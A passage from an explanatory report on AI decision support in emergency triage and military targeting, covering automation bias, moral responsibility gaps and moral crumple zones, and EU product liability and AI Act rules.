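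Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people, but his study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The second set of forecasts also began two months after the launch, too soon for many people to have come to depend on ChatGPT. And Metaculus forecasters are unusually good. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.084, while the best model scored 0.161 (lower is better). The result is some reassurance about skilled people who have plenty of time, but it is weak evidence about how a tired dispatcher would do.

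Another of Spiro's results may matter more for oversight. Even before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters tended to overestimate on much the same subjects as the models do. He compared only five subjects, so this could be a coincidence, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if models learn their biases from what people write, a reviewer could share them without ever having used a model.

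### Choosing targets in war

Armies now use software to help choose what to attack, and a person's approval may be the last step before somebody dies. The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with data from many sources to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a unit of 20 people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

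If the two groups handled the same number of targets, the staff time spent on each one fell by about 99%. Much of the time saved had probably been spent moving information between desks, which is no loss, but each extra person who handled a file might have spotted a mistake in it.

Kahn and colleagues state as fact that the United States has used AI decision support in its war against Iran, and that this was a key reason it could attack thousands of targets in a short period. They write more cautiously that US Central Command "reportedly" used Maven extensively, so that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. We can't tell from either claim how long those commanders spent on each target or how many they rejected. Faster delivery could even give commanders more time for review, if they didn't use that time for more strikes.

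The most disputed case is Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, published allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that in the early weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

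The Israeli military denied this, saying it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

All sides agree that Lavender existed and that people formally approved the strikes, but they disagree about what approval involved. Kahn and colleagues say that Israel used Lavender and another system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations, a claim that fits the military's description poorly. But they think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

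If the allegation is true, the main fault in the review was that the officers were checking whether the target was a man, which can't reveal that he is the wrong man. An hour spent on that check would catch no more of those errors than 20 seconds would.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, somebody made the most important decisions before any officer saw a name, by setting how confident the system had to be and how many civilian deaths to allow. These are value judgements, like the cost ratio in triage. An officer who applies these limits to each case does not check whether the limits are right, however long she takes.

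### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence, and in an emergency casualties have to wait while this happens. If one reviewer spends five minutes on each of 12 casualties, the last decision comes an hour after the first review began. It may be better to let the machine act at once on choices that people can reverse, such as the order of a queue, and have the reviewer decide the irreversible ones, such as withdrawing a ventilator. Somebody should examine the machine's decisions afterwards and have the power to stop the system.

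The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the machine and could expose its likely mistakes. A nurse has such evidence if she can see the patient as well as the score. Designers sometimes ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the recommendation. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine. Recording an opinion first seems to help little when people are unsure of it and have no further information to consult.

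Reviewers also get less practice at catching mistakes as machines improve. If a program makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases and a reviewer sees 50 cases a day, she will see a mistake about once a month. Planting errors in drills would give her more practice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of failures in cars, airliners and air defence, cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes. The West Point results give some tentative support for training.

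For oversight to work, the person with the evidence must also be able to refuse the decision. Under New York's ventilator guideline, the patient's doctor has the evidence but a triage officer makes the decision. This protects patients from a doctor's favouritism and spares the doctor from choosing between them. But the doctor, who is most likely to notice when the rule doesn't fit a patient, can't set it aside. A hospital could address this and keep most of the benefit by letting the doctor pause a decision and send it to a second officer.

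The experiments say least about the fear of punishment, since none of them penalised anyone for refusing. A simple calculation suggests that it could matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer expects four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the machine as for wrongly following it. If $p$ is the probability that the machine is wrong, overruling it is safer for her only when

$$p>4(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>0.8.$$

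She would then approve a recommendation she thought was 75% likely to be wrong. A hospital could accidentally create this pressure by investigating every refusal and no approvals. Exempting refusals from scrutiny would be a mistake, as the Vincennes case shows. Investigating a sample of both by the same standard would remove the imbalance and show the hospital how often its reviewers were right to refuse.

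## Is anyone morally responsible when the outcome is bad?

A reviewer who expects blame for overruling a machine is predicting how other people will react. Whether she or anyone else would deserve blame is a separate question.

In an invented case, Carla arrives at an emergency department with stomach pain and internal bleeding. Blood loss normally makes the heart race, but Carla takes a beta blocker, a common heart drug that slows the pulse. The hospital sorts waiting patients with a program trained on the decisions of Ruth, the hospital's most respected triage nurse. Nobody gave the program access to medication lists, so it scores Carla's steady pulse as reassuring and ranks her last of 30 patients. The nurse on duty accepts the ranking, and Carla dies in the waiting room.

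Several people helped cause her death. The developer left out the medication lists, the hospital bought the program, the nurse accepted its ranking, and Ruth's decisions shaped it. But someone can cause a death, and owe the family something, without deserving blame. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle, she isn't to blame, but she should tell the family what happened, and her hospital should perhaps compensate them even if it did nothing wrong.

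### When blame is fair

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives two conditions for holding a person responsible. She must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on those facts. Many people would add that ignorance is no excuse if she should have found out.

With ordinary machines, these conditions make the operator responsible while the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. The instructions give the user control by telling him what to expect, though for a candle everyone already knows them.

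Sometimes nobody is at fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias thinks we would blame nobody and would share the cost of the accident.

### The argument for a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due although no person meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias argues that machines that learn will produce more and more of these gaps:

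1. We can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge and control of it.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it follows as it gains experience.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can therefore predict or control everything it does.
4. So for some of the things it does, we can't fairly blame anyone.

He illustrates this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory.

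The third step is less damaging than it looks, because someone who can't predict a particular mistake may still be able to foresee that kind of mistake. Carla's developer couldn't have predicted that Carla would come last, but an emergency doctor could have told the developer that beta blockers hide a fast pulse. Matthias partly accepts this, saying in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers.

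A triage program may also stop learning before anyone uses it, and its developer can then test the exact version that hospitals will run. Matthias would still have a point about neural networks, because people can't read off what a network has learned and can only test how it behaves. But the gap would then cover only mistakes that no reasonable test would have revealed, and there are probably far fewer of those than he had in mind.

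Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets:

1. A war is just only if we can hold somebody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers aren't responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because its decisions are its own.
3. The officer who sends it isn't responsible either, because he doesn't control what it decides.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
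5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's conclusion that we could still insist on blaming the officer, but would then sometimes blame him entirely for actions he had no control over.

Sparrow's argument concerns a much more capable machine than the triage program. In his example, an aircraft, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He says weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. Carla's program had no purposes of its own, so its developer can't say the ranking was the program's decision and not hers.

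Sparrow's defence of the first premise applies to hospitals more easily. He argues that taking a life without anyone accepting responsibility treats the victim like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Carla's family have at least as strong a claim to an explanation, but it might show that nobody was at fault. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to identify anyone responsible.

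### The developer, the hospital and the two nurses

Whether the developer is to blame depends on what she should have known. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) explains why developers so often miss things. They have to set general rules in advance, using the information that seems relevant at the time, and the rules fail when something important changes and the inputs don't include it. The people who do the work know many of these exceptions from experience, but that knowledge is hard to write down. Carla's developer was careless if she never asked an emergency nurse what can make a pulse misleading, but she is much harder to blame if she asked several and none mentioned beta blockers.

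The hospital knew less than the developer about the program, but it controlled how staff used the program. It could have tested the program on its own records, and it decided how many patients one nurse would supervise. A manager who skipped the tests to save money deserves some blame even if he knew nothing about beta blockers.

The nurse on duty had the formal power to move Carla up the list. Longo cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. The nurse may well have had all of these except the information. She is partly to blame if she saw that Carla was pale and sweating and ignored it, but not if she was responsible for 30 patients and the screen showed her only a rank.

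Ruth has the best excuse. If she had seen Carla in person, she would probably have asked what medicines Carla was taking. The program learned from Ruth's decisions but didn't learn to ask the questions she asks. If Ruth had routinely made Black patients wait longer, she would deserve blame for that, and the program might have copied the habit. Whether she also deserved blame for the program repeating it would depend on whether she knew about the program and had any say in it.

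In real cases, each of these people may be slightly at fault, and each can blame someone else. Longo describes how designers say they built only an early framework, implementers say they followed protocol, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted on its own. Bellenguez and colleagues add that when people divide responsibility, each may assume that the other will handle a difficult case. Carla's developer might have expected hospitals to check for misleading pulses, while the hospital assumed that the developer had done so.

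### Answering for a proxy

Ruth's position would be worse if the program officially acted on her behalf. In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney (2023) considers software that represents an absent person, for example at a meeting. She distinguishes a full proxy from someone who merely stands in. If a stranger keeps your place in a queue, you aren't responsible for how he behaves. But if Bill asks John to vote for him at a council meeting, John's vote counts as Bill's, and Bill is responsible for its consequences, though not for a fight John starts there.

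A proxy often doesn't know what the person would want. Suppose Bill has told John, his proxy, whom to vote for, and the candidate turns out to be a fraud just before the vote. John can use common sense or ask Bill's friends, but software would have to infer Bill's wishes from its data. Sweeney concludes that people with software proxies risk being held responsible for things they would never have done. Telling the software to do nothing when it is unsure wouldn't remove the risk, because doing nothing can also cause harm.

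By that distinction, Ruth's program stands in for her, so its ranking isn't Ruth's. A medic who agreed to let a machine decide in her name, as DARPA's research might eventually allow, would be in a position closer to Bill's. Her consent would give her some duties, such as checking how the machine behaves and saying when nobody should use it. But it wouldn't give her the knowledge and control that fair blame requires. If the machine did something she would have rejected and could not have foreseen, she might owe the victims an explanation without being to blame.

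Sweeney's argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction about whom people will blame than as an account of who deserves blame. She also warns that an employer might set up such proxies to have an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

### Does a blameless death leave a gap?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the philosopher Daniel Tigard's argument that responsibility gaps don't exist. If we can trace a harm to a person who deserves blame, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame, so there is still no gap.

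Tigard's argument seems right about blame. If nobody could have known about the flaw in the program, Carla's death resembles the loss of the Mars vehicle, and punishing somebody anyway would add an injustice. But the argument leaves open whether something besides blame is missing. Before the hospital bought the program, Carla's family could have asked the nurse why she had left Carla until last, and now the nurse may not be able to tell them.

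Other philosophers look for blame in the decision to use the machine. Schieman, discussing Sparrow's argument, grants that people who release lethal robots will, in an obvious sense, be responsible for what the robots do. According to Danaher, Sven Nyholm compares machines to people working under a supervisor, who can be responsible without controlling every act. Others compare machines to trained animals.

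Tracing works well when somebody ignored a known risk, but it can also lead to a decision that was right. Suppose the hospital's nurses used to miss 20 emergencies in every 1,000, and careful tests showed that they would miss 12 with the program. The hospital would have been right to adopt it, even though some patients would still die. The nurses might even have caught Carla's emergency without the program. The hospital should tell her family this and fix the program, but it doesn't deserve blame for making the choice that saved more people.

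Institutions can take on duties that no individual could carry out. A hospital can keep records, pay compensation and change its procedures long after everyone involved has left. Longo recommends assigning these duties explicitly, in proportion to each person's ability and authority. In the crisis systems he discusses, engineers would answer for whether the display conveyed uncertainty, operators for when they intervened, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and managers for training and procedures. This wouldn't make people blameworthy if they had done nothing wrong, but it would reduce the number of cases in which everyone reasonably believed a task was someone else's job.

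It helps to separate the things that can be missing. Longo summarises four gaps that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish. Applied to Carla, with a possible remedy for each, they are as follows:

| Gap | What it would mean in Carla's case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for her death | Nothing, if nobody was at fault |
| Moral accountability | The staff can't explain to her family why she came last | A record of the inputs and how each affected the rank |
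| Public accountability | The public can't find out how the hospital ranks patients | Published rules and test results |
| Active responsibility | Nobody has the knowledge, ability and motivation to prevent such errors | Someone with the data, the time and the power to stop the program |

Tigard's argument applies to the first row. The other three gaps can exist whether or not anyone was at fault, and people can do something about all three. For a hospital choosing a triage program, the last gap is the most urgent, because it is the only one that, if closed, could have saved Carla.

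### Could the machine be responsible?

The philosopher Christian List suggests that some AI systems could themselves bear responsibility. Danaher explains that List builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit, in which they argued that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can judge them on the relevant evidence, and has the control to act on its judgement. We already hold companies responsible for what they do, although a company has no single mind. If a company can meet those conditions, a machine might be able to as well.

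Carla's program clearly doesn't meet them. It made a morally significant choice, but it had no way to consider whether leaving a patient until last was wrong. A language model is a harder case because it can discuss the ethics of triage at length. But producing a good moral argument doesn't show that a system will act on it. For example, some models answered differently when researchers changed the format of a question.

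Punishment is another obstacle. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, describes the worry that if a sophisticated AI caused harm, there would be no appropriate target for punishment. A fine can hurt a company's owners and make its managers more careful, but a triage program has no money or reputation of its own to lose, and its developer can correct it without blaming it.

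Even if a future system met List's conditions, that wouldn't excuse the people around it, just as we can blame both a company and the director who broke its rules. A hospital that held its program responsible would still have to explain why it had put the program in charge of the waiting room.

### Should we welcome some gaps?

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good, whereas most of these writers treat a gap as something to close or explain away. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and someone has to sacrifice one of them. One of his examples is a doctor who can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both.

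There are two standard reasons to deny that this is tragic. The doctor can't save both patients, so perhaps she has no obligation to save both. Or perhaps her obligation to one patient outweighs and cancels her obligation to the other, for example because the first has more years of healthy life ahead. Danaher's answer comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. If you believe you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday. But if you want both a beach holiday and a summer in New York, choosing the beach doesn't stop you from wanting New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like conflicts of desire, so the doctor who saves one patient will still feel that she failed the other.

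Danaher thinks that even people who reject this philosophy should accept that such choices feel tragic and that the feeling is a heavy burden. Relying on the feeling makes his case for machines easier to accept but also weaker, because if the doctor did nothing wrong, convincing her of that might help her as much as handing her decisions to a machine.

He describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can pretend that it isn't tragic, which spares them distress but depends on ignoring the truth. They can make the choice and live with it, which develops moral character but exposes them to guilt and unfair blame. Or they can delegate it. That relieves one person but usually burdens another, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to.

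Danaher argues that a machine can take over the choice without suffering. But this relieves people only if nobody then blames whoever delegated the choice. The responsibility gap is therefore part of the benefit, and he thinks people should accept in advance that making the choice isn't their job.

He applies the argument only to tragic choices, and only to machines that are reliable and take account of the competing values. He also accepts that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

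Danaher's argument doesn't excuse anyone for Carla's death, because ranking her last was a mistake, not a tragic choice. With her medication list, the program might have ranked her near the top. The argument does fit the choice between two patients who need the same ventilator and have equally good prospects. Giving that choice to a machine would spare a triage officer following New York's guideline from having to live with it.

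It is uncertain whether this would spare people much distress. Longo reviews research which found that physical distance doesn't reliably protect drone operators from psychological harm. They can feel "tragic remorse" even when they broke no rule and nobody assigned them responsibility. The comparison is imperfect because those operators were still watching and taking part, but somebody would still have to disconnect the ventilator if a machine decided which patient should lose it.

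A coin doesn't suffer either, so we may not need an intelligent machine. Danaher replies that a lottery suits evenly balanced cases, but that other decisions, such as dividing money among many hospitals and treatments, require weighing many considerations. That is true, but when one option can be better supported than another, the people who lose out have more reason to ask how the decision was made. A hospital that loses half its budget has far more to ask about than a patient who loses a fair lottery.

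### Using the machine as an excuse

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision to a machine doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility. In Danaher's version of his example, a hospital's managers let a machine decide how to divide the budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had made the decision themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why choosing to let a machine make it should leave them less responsible.

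Danaher compares the managers to two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to do it. Their decision to go to the arbitrator may be entirely reasonable even if his ruling turns out badly, and they use him to keep the two decisions separate. Danaher adds that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not they delegate the choice.

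The comparison supports part of his claim. But the farmers can ask an arbitrator for his reasons and complain if he took a bribe, so they have exchanged one responsible person for another. The hospital's managers can hold nobody responsible except the machine's developer and themselves.

This matters because institutions have an incentive to blame machines for their own decisions. Danaher discusses what Rubel and colleagues call "agency laundering", which means obscuring one's own responsibility by delegating a decision. Their example is Facebook, which let advertisers target antisemitic categories and then blamed the complexity of its algorithm. Stanford's administrators similarly blamed their vaccine allocation formula, although people had chosen every rule in it.

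A 2025 experiment suggests that delegation can tempt individuals too. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal than when they reported the rolls themselves or had to write explicit rules. A vague goal let them benefit from cheating without asking for it. Misreporting a die roll is very different from rationing care, but a manager who tells a developer to "improve efficiency" can benefit in the same way.

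Danaher's main protection against this is to discuss openly, before anyone delegates a decision, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. He also suggests social insurance funds that would compensate victims without finding anyone liable.

These proposals are sensible, but the institution itself may have created the tragic choice. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators for 15 patients because its managers cancelled an order for ten more. The triage officer faces a tragic choice, and sparing her the blame seems humane. It would be wrong to spare the managers too, since their decision created the shortage. A discussion limited to who should get the ventilators would overlook that decision.

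Danaher also suggests that we might sometimes prefer an opaque machine because it would hide the painful trade-offs. This is the least convincing part of his paper. Researchers discovered that the New York guideline had no instruction for a score of 7 when they tried to program the rule, which they could do because the state had published it. If the rule had been opaque, the mistake would have been harder to find, and some patients might have died as a result.

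His proposal would be better if it left only the culpability gap open. The person at the bedside could decline blame for a tragic choice, but the institution would still have to publish the rule, explain its results and look for mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system.

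One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off without warning. The pilots then made serious errors and lost control of the aircraft, but years of relying on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Longo shows how a disaster service could create the same problem with a system that sorts casualties from the air. The display gives each casualty a category and a single confidence score, which hides anything that interfered with the reading. The operator approves the category. When a casualty dies, investigators find the operator's name next to the decision in the log, but no record of how uncertain the reading was or what she could have known.

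Requiring a human to approve each decision can make this worse. Longo cites research suggesting that such requirements may encourage people to approve recommendations automatically and move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. An organisation that appoints a supervisor to prevent a responsibility gap might create a crumple zone instead.

Meaningful human control is supposed to prevent both problems. Longo, drawing on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, gives it two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system satisfies tracking if its behavior responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. It satisfies tracing if at least one person or institution understands what the system can do, what effects it might have, and their own role in producing those effects.

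Carla's program failed the tracking condition because it couldn't respond to her medication, however closely the nurse watched it. It might also have failed the tracing condition if neither the developer nor the nurses understood both the program and emergency medicine. Formally naming someone as responsible wouldn't have fixed either problem.

These conditions help identify who can fairly be blamed, but they shouldn't become a way to avoid blame. A manager who knowingly buys a system that nobody understands has failed to secure meaningful control, which is a reason to blame him.

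Longo also recommends that investigators distinguish three reasons an operator might have acted wrongly. She may have been overloaded or not competent to do the task, she may have knowingly broken a rule, or she may have reasonably disagreed with the rule. Only the second clearly calls for blame. Investigators can tell these apart only if the log records what the operator could see and what reasons she had at the time, as well as which button she pressed.

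### Whom people blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's concern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine had killed a pedestrian. One of the two could override the other. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

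Carla's case is the second kind if the nurse could have noticed something was wrong. People might then focus on the nurse and pay too little attention to the program. The researchers concluded something similar about cars, and worried that juries would underreact to faulty automation.

People may also expect different choices from machines. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, gave 316 participants a dilemma in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

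If this also applies to triage, a doctor who withdraws a ventilator from one patient to save another might receive more blame than a machine that makes the same choice. A hospital could then reduce criticism by letting a machine decide, even if the decision were no better. But both experiments used short descriptions of imaginary events and took place before hospitals and patients could consult modern language models. They also measured whom people blame, which can't show who deserves blame.

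### What scale changes

Suppose that, because the developer left out one input, beta blockers cause a dangerous ranking for one patient in 5,000. A hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year would have ten such patients annually, and 300 similar hospitals using the program would have 3,000.

If neither developer had any idea how many hospitals would buy the program, the one whose mistake reached 300 hospitals was no more careless than one who made the same mistake for a single hospital, only unluckier. But developers usually know roughly how widely they hope to sell, and skipping tests is much harder to excuse when a program is meant for many hospitals. Suppose that 500 hours of extra testing would have revealed the problem. That comes to 50 hours for each dangerous ranking prevented in the first year if one hospital uses the program, but only ten minutes if 300 do.

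A developer's duty to check therefore grows with the number of users, but her ability to foresee what will happen doesn't. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that this ability may even shrink. If she works with one hospital, she can ask its nurses about unusual cases. With 300 hospitals, she can consult only a sample, and the nurses she asks will disagree. She also has to settle more questions in advance, because nobody can reconsider them each time the program runs.

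Users may also become less able to catch mistakes. Bellenguez and colleagues describe "ethical deskilling", in which experienced people gradually stop examining decisions for themselves and newcomers never learn how. They mainly argue for this effect and don't measure it. If they are right, a hospital that used the program for ten years might have few nurses left who would think to ask Carla about her medicines. People who use a triage chatbot at home would never have had a nurse's experience in the first place.

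Some harms are visible only when many people's choices are added together. Bellenguez and colleagues give the example of navigation apps that send drivers down quiet residential streets. Each driver takes a sensible shortcut and can't see that thousands of others are doing the same. It took years of use and formal studies to show the effects. Although the drivers contributed to the problem, it would be unreasonable to blame any of them for failing to foresee it.

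Ruth's position changes least. The program may repeat one of her habits more often in a week than she did in her career, but she has no more control over it than before, so she is no more to blame when the harm is greater.

No individual could repair the damage either. The developer can't explain herself to 3,000 families, and she probably couldn't compensate even one. Her company can correct the program everywhere, write to the families and set money aside for them. It can also notice the mistake sooner. A hospital with ten such patients a year might attribute each case to bad luck, but a company that collected the records of all 300 hospitals could see what the patients had in common. If it sells the program without arranging to collect those records, it deserves blame for that, even if nobody could have predicted the problem with beta blockers.

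## Who is liable in law?

Carla's developer may not be to blame if she consulted several nurses and none mentioned beta blockers, but a court could still order her company to pay. Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying money, and only some kinds depend on fault.

| Kind of liability | Who answers | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, or their employer | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and so caused damage |
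| Product liability | Usually the manufacturer | The product was defective and the defect caused damage |
| State responsibility | A state | Conduct that counts as the state's own broke one of its international obligations |

### Suing the hospital

Elena, an imagined patient with diabetes, arrives at an emergency department vomiting and breathing fast. A triage program recommends a doctor's appointment within two days, the nurse agrees, and Elena goes home. She has ketoacidosis, which has permanently damaged her kidneys by the time she returns.

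Her first option is to sue the hospital for negligence. Hospitals owe their patients a duty of care, which can cover more than medical decisions. In Darnley v Croydon (2018), a receptionist wrongly told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours. He went home and suffered brain damage, and the UK Supreme Court held the hospital liable. Hospitals presumably owe the same duty when a screen gives the information.

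Carelessness is harder to prove. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have done the same. If most nurses in the country follow the same program, Elena's nurse can cite their practice as a defence. Judges can reject a common practice that makes no sense, but wide use would still make the program's advice easier to defend. Elena may do better to argue that the hospital tested the program carelessly, but she needs the hospital's records to do so.

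She must also show that the delay caused her injury. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a late diagnosis cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Britain's highest court refused him compensation because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. Some countries, including France, compensate people for a lost chance.

The English rule can compensate too few or too many patients when a program repeats a mistake. Suppose a program sends home 1,000 patients who then suffer kidney damage, and prompt treatment would have prevented the damage in 40% of them. The program has injured about 400 people, but if nothing distinguishes them from the rest, no patient can prove that the program injured her. The hospital would owe nothing, even if everyone agreed that it was careless. If the figure were 60%, all 1,000 could win, including the 400 whom treatment wouldn't have helped.

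### Suing the manufacturer

Elena could also sue the company that made the program. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. If the company first sold its program in January 2027, Elena would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

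Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, which explain how legislators meant the rules to work, the test is what the public at large may expect, and a warning can't make a defective product safe. The company couldn't escape liability by printing "may miss ketoacidosis" in the manual.

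The test is harder to apply if the program worked as intended. Suppose it estimated a 5% chance that Elena needed emergency care, and its designers had set the threshold for referral at 9% because they judged a missed emergency to be ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A court that called this a defect would be rejecting their value judgement. With any threshold above zero, the program will send some sick people home, so the fact that Elena was one of them shouldn't be enough to prove a defect.

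The directive makes proof easier in four situations:

- If Elena has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- It does the same if the program breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. One example is a program that lacks the logs the law requires.
- It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
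- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because of the technology's complexity, Elena need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Copying could help Elena, because under the recitals a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Courts could naturally treat identical copies of a program the same way, though they have not yet settled how this applies to software.

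The law assigns liability even where philosophers dispute who is to blame. Matthias thought nobody could fairly be blamed when a lift taught itself to strand a passenger, but under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The nurse's mistake does not reduce what the company owes Elena, so it is harder to use the nurse as a moral crumple zone. The company may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

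Even under liability without fault, a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence for the product. If the defect was undiscoverable, nobody deserves blame either, and Elena may have to rely on her own insurance or public benefits.

The directive expressly treats an AI system as a product, even if people use it free of charge, but it doesn't treat information as one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided, under the older law, that a newspaper wasn't liable as a manufacturer for printing harmful advice about a horseradish remedy. The company behind a medical chatbot might argue that its answers are also just information, but that argument looks weak when the system itself produces the advice.

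Each member state has to write the directive into national law. Germany published its version on 27 October 2026, according to *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain was still at an early stage in late October. The 1985 rules still govern products sold before the new ones take effect, though a substantial update can make an old program count as a new one.

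Britain may also bring software and AI under its strict product liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and a final report is due late that year.

### The AI Act's rules for emergencies

Product liability applies after somebody is hurt, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent the injury. The Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including software that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sorts emergency patients.

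The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which could change before the final version, classifies a program that listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity as high-risk, even if the call-taker makes the decision. It doesn't classify a program that only transcribes the call as high-risk. A tool that shows responders where casualties are and how warm their bodies are can qualify for an exemption if it doesn't rank the casualties. That exemption may be too generous, since a casualty missing from the display will probably wait longer.

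The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and build in logging. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent supervisors and monitor the system's performance. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine, which is not paid to Elena.

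None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the emergency uses on the Act's list. Legislators said that delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Some triage software counts as high-risk by another route. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that this route covers products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment before sale. The deadline for these products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A program that only sorts a queue could therefore face the AI Act's duties eight months before one that assesses patients clinically, although the clinical program can probably do more harm. Until then, medical device law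 still applies to the clinical program.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old triage program indefinitely without meeting the duties, provided nobody significantly redesigned it.

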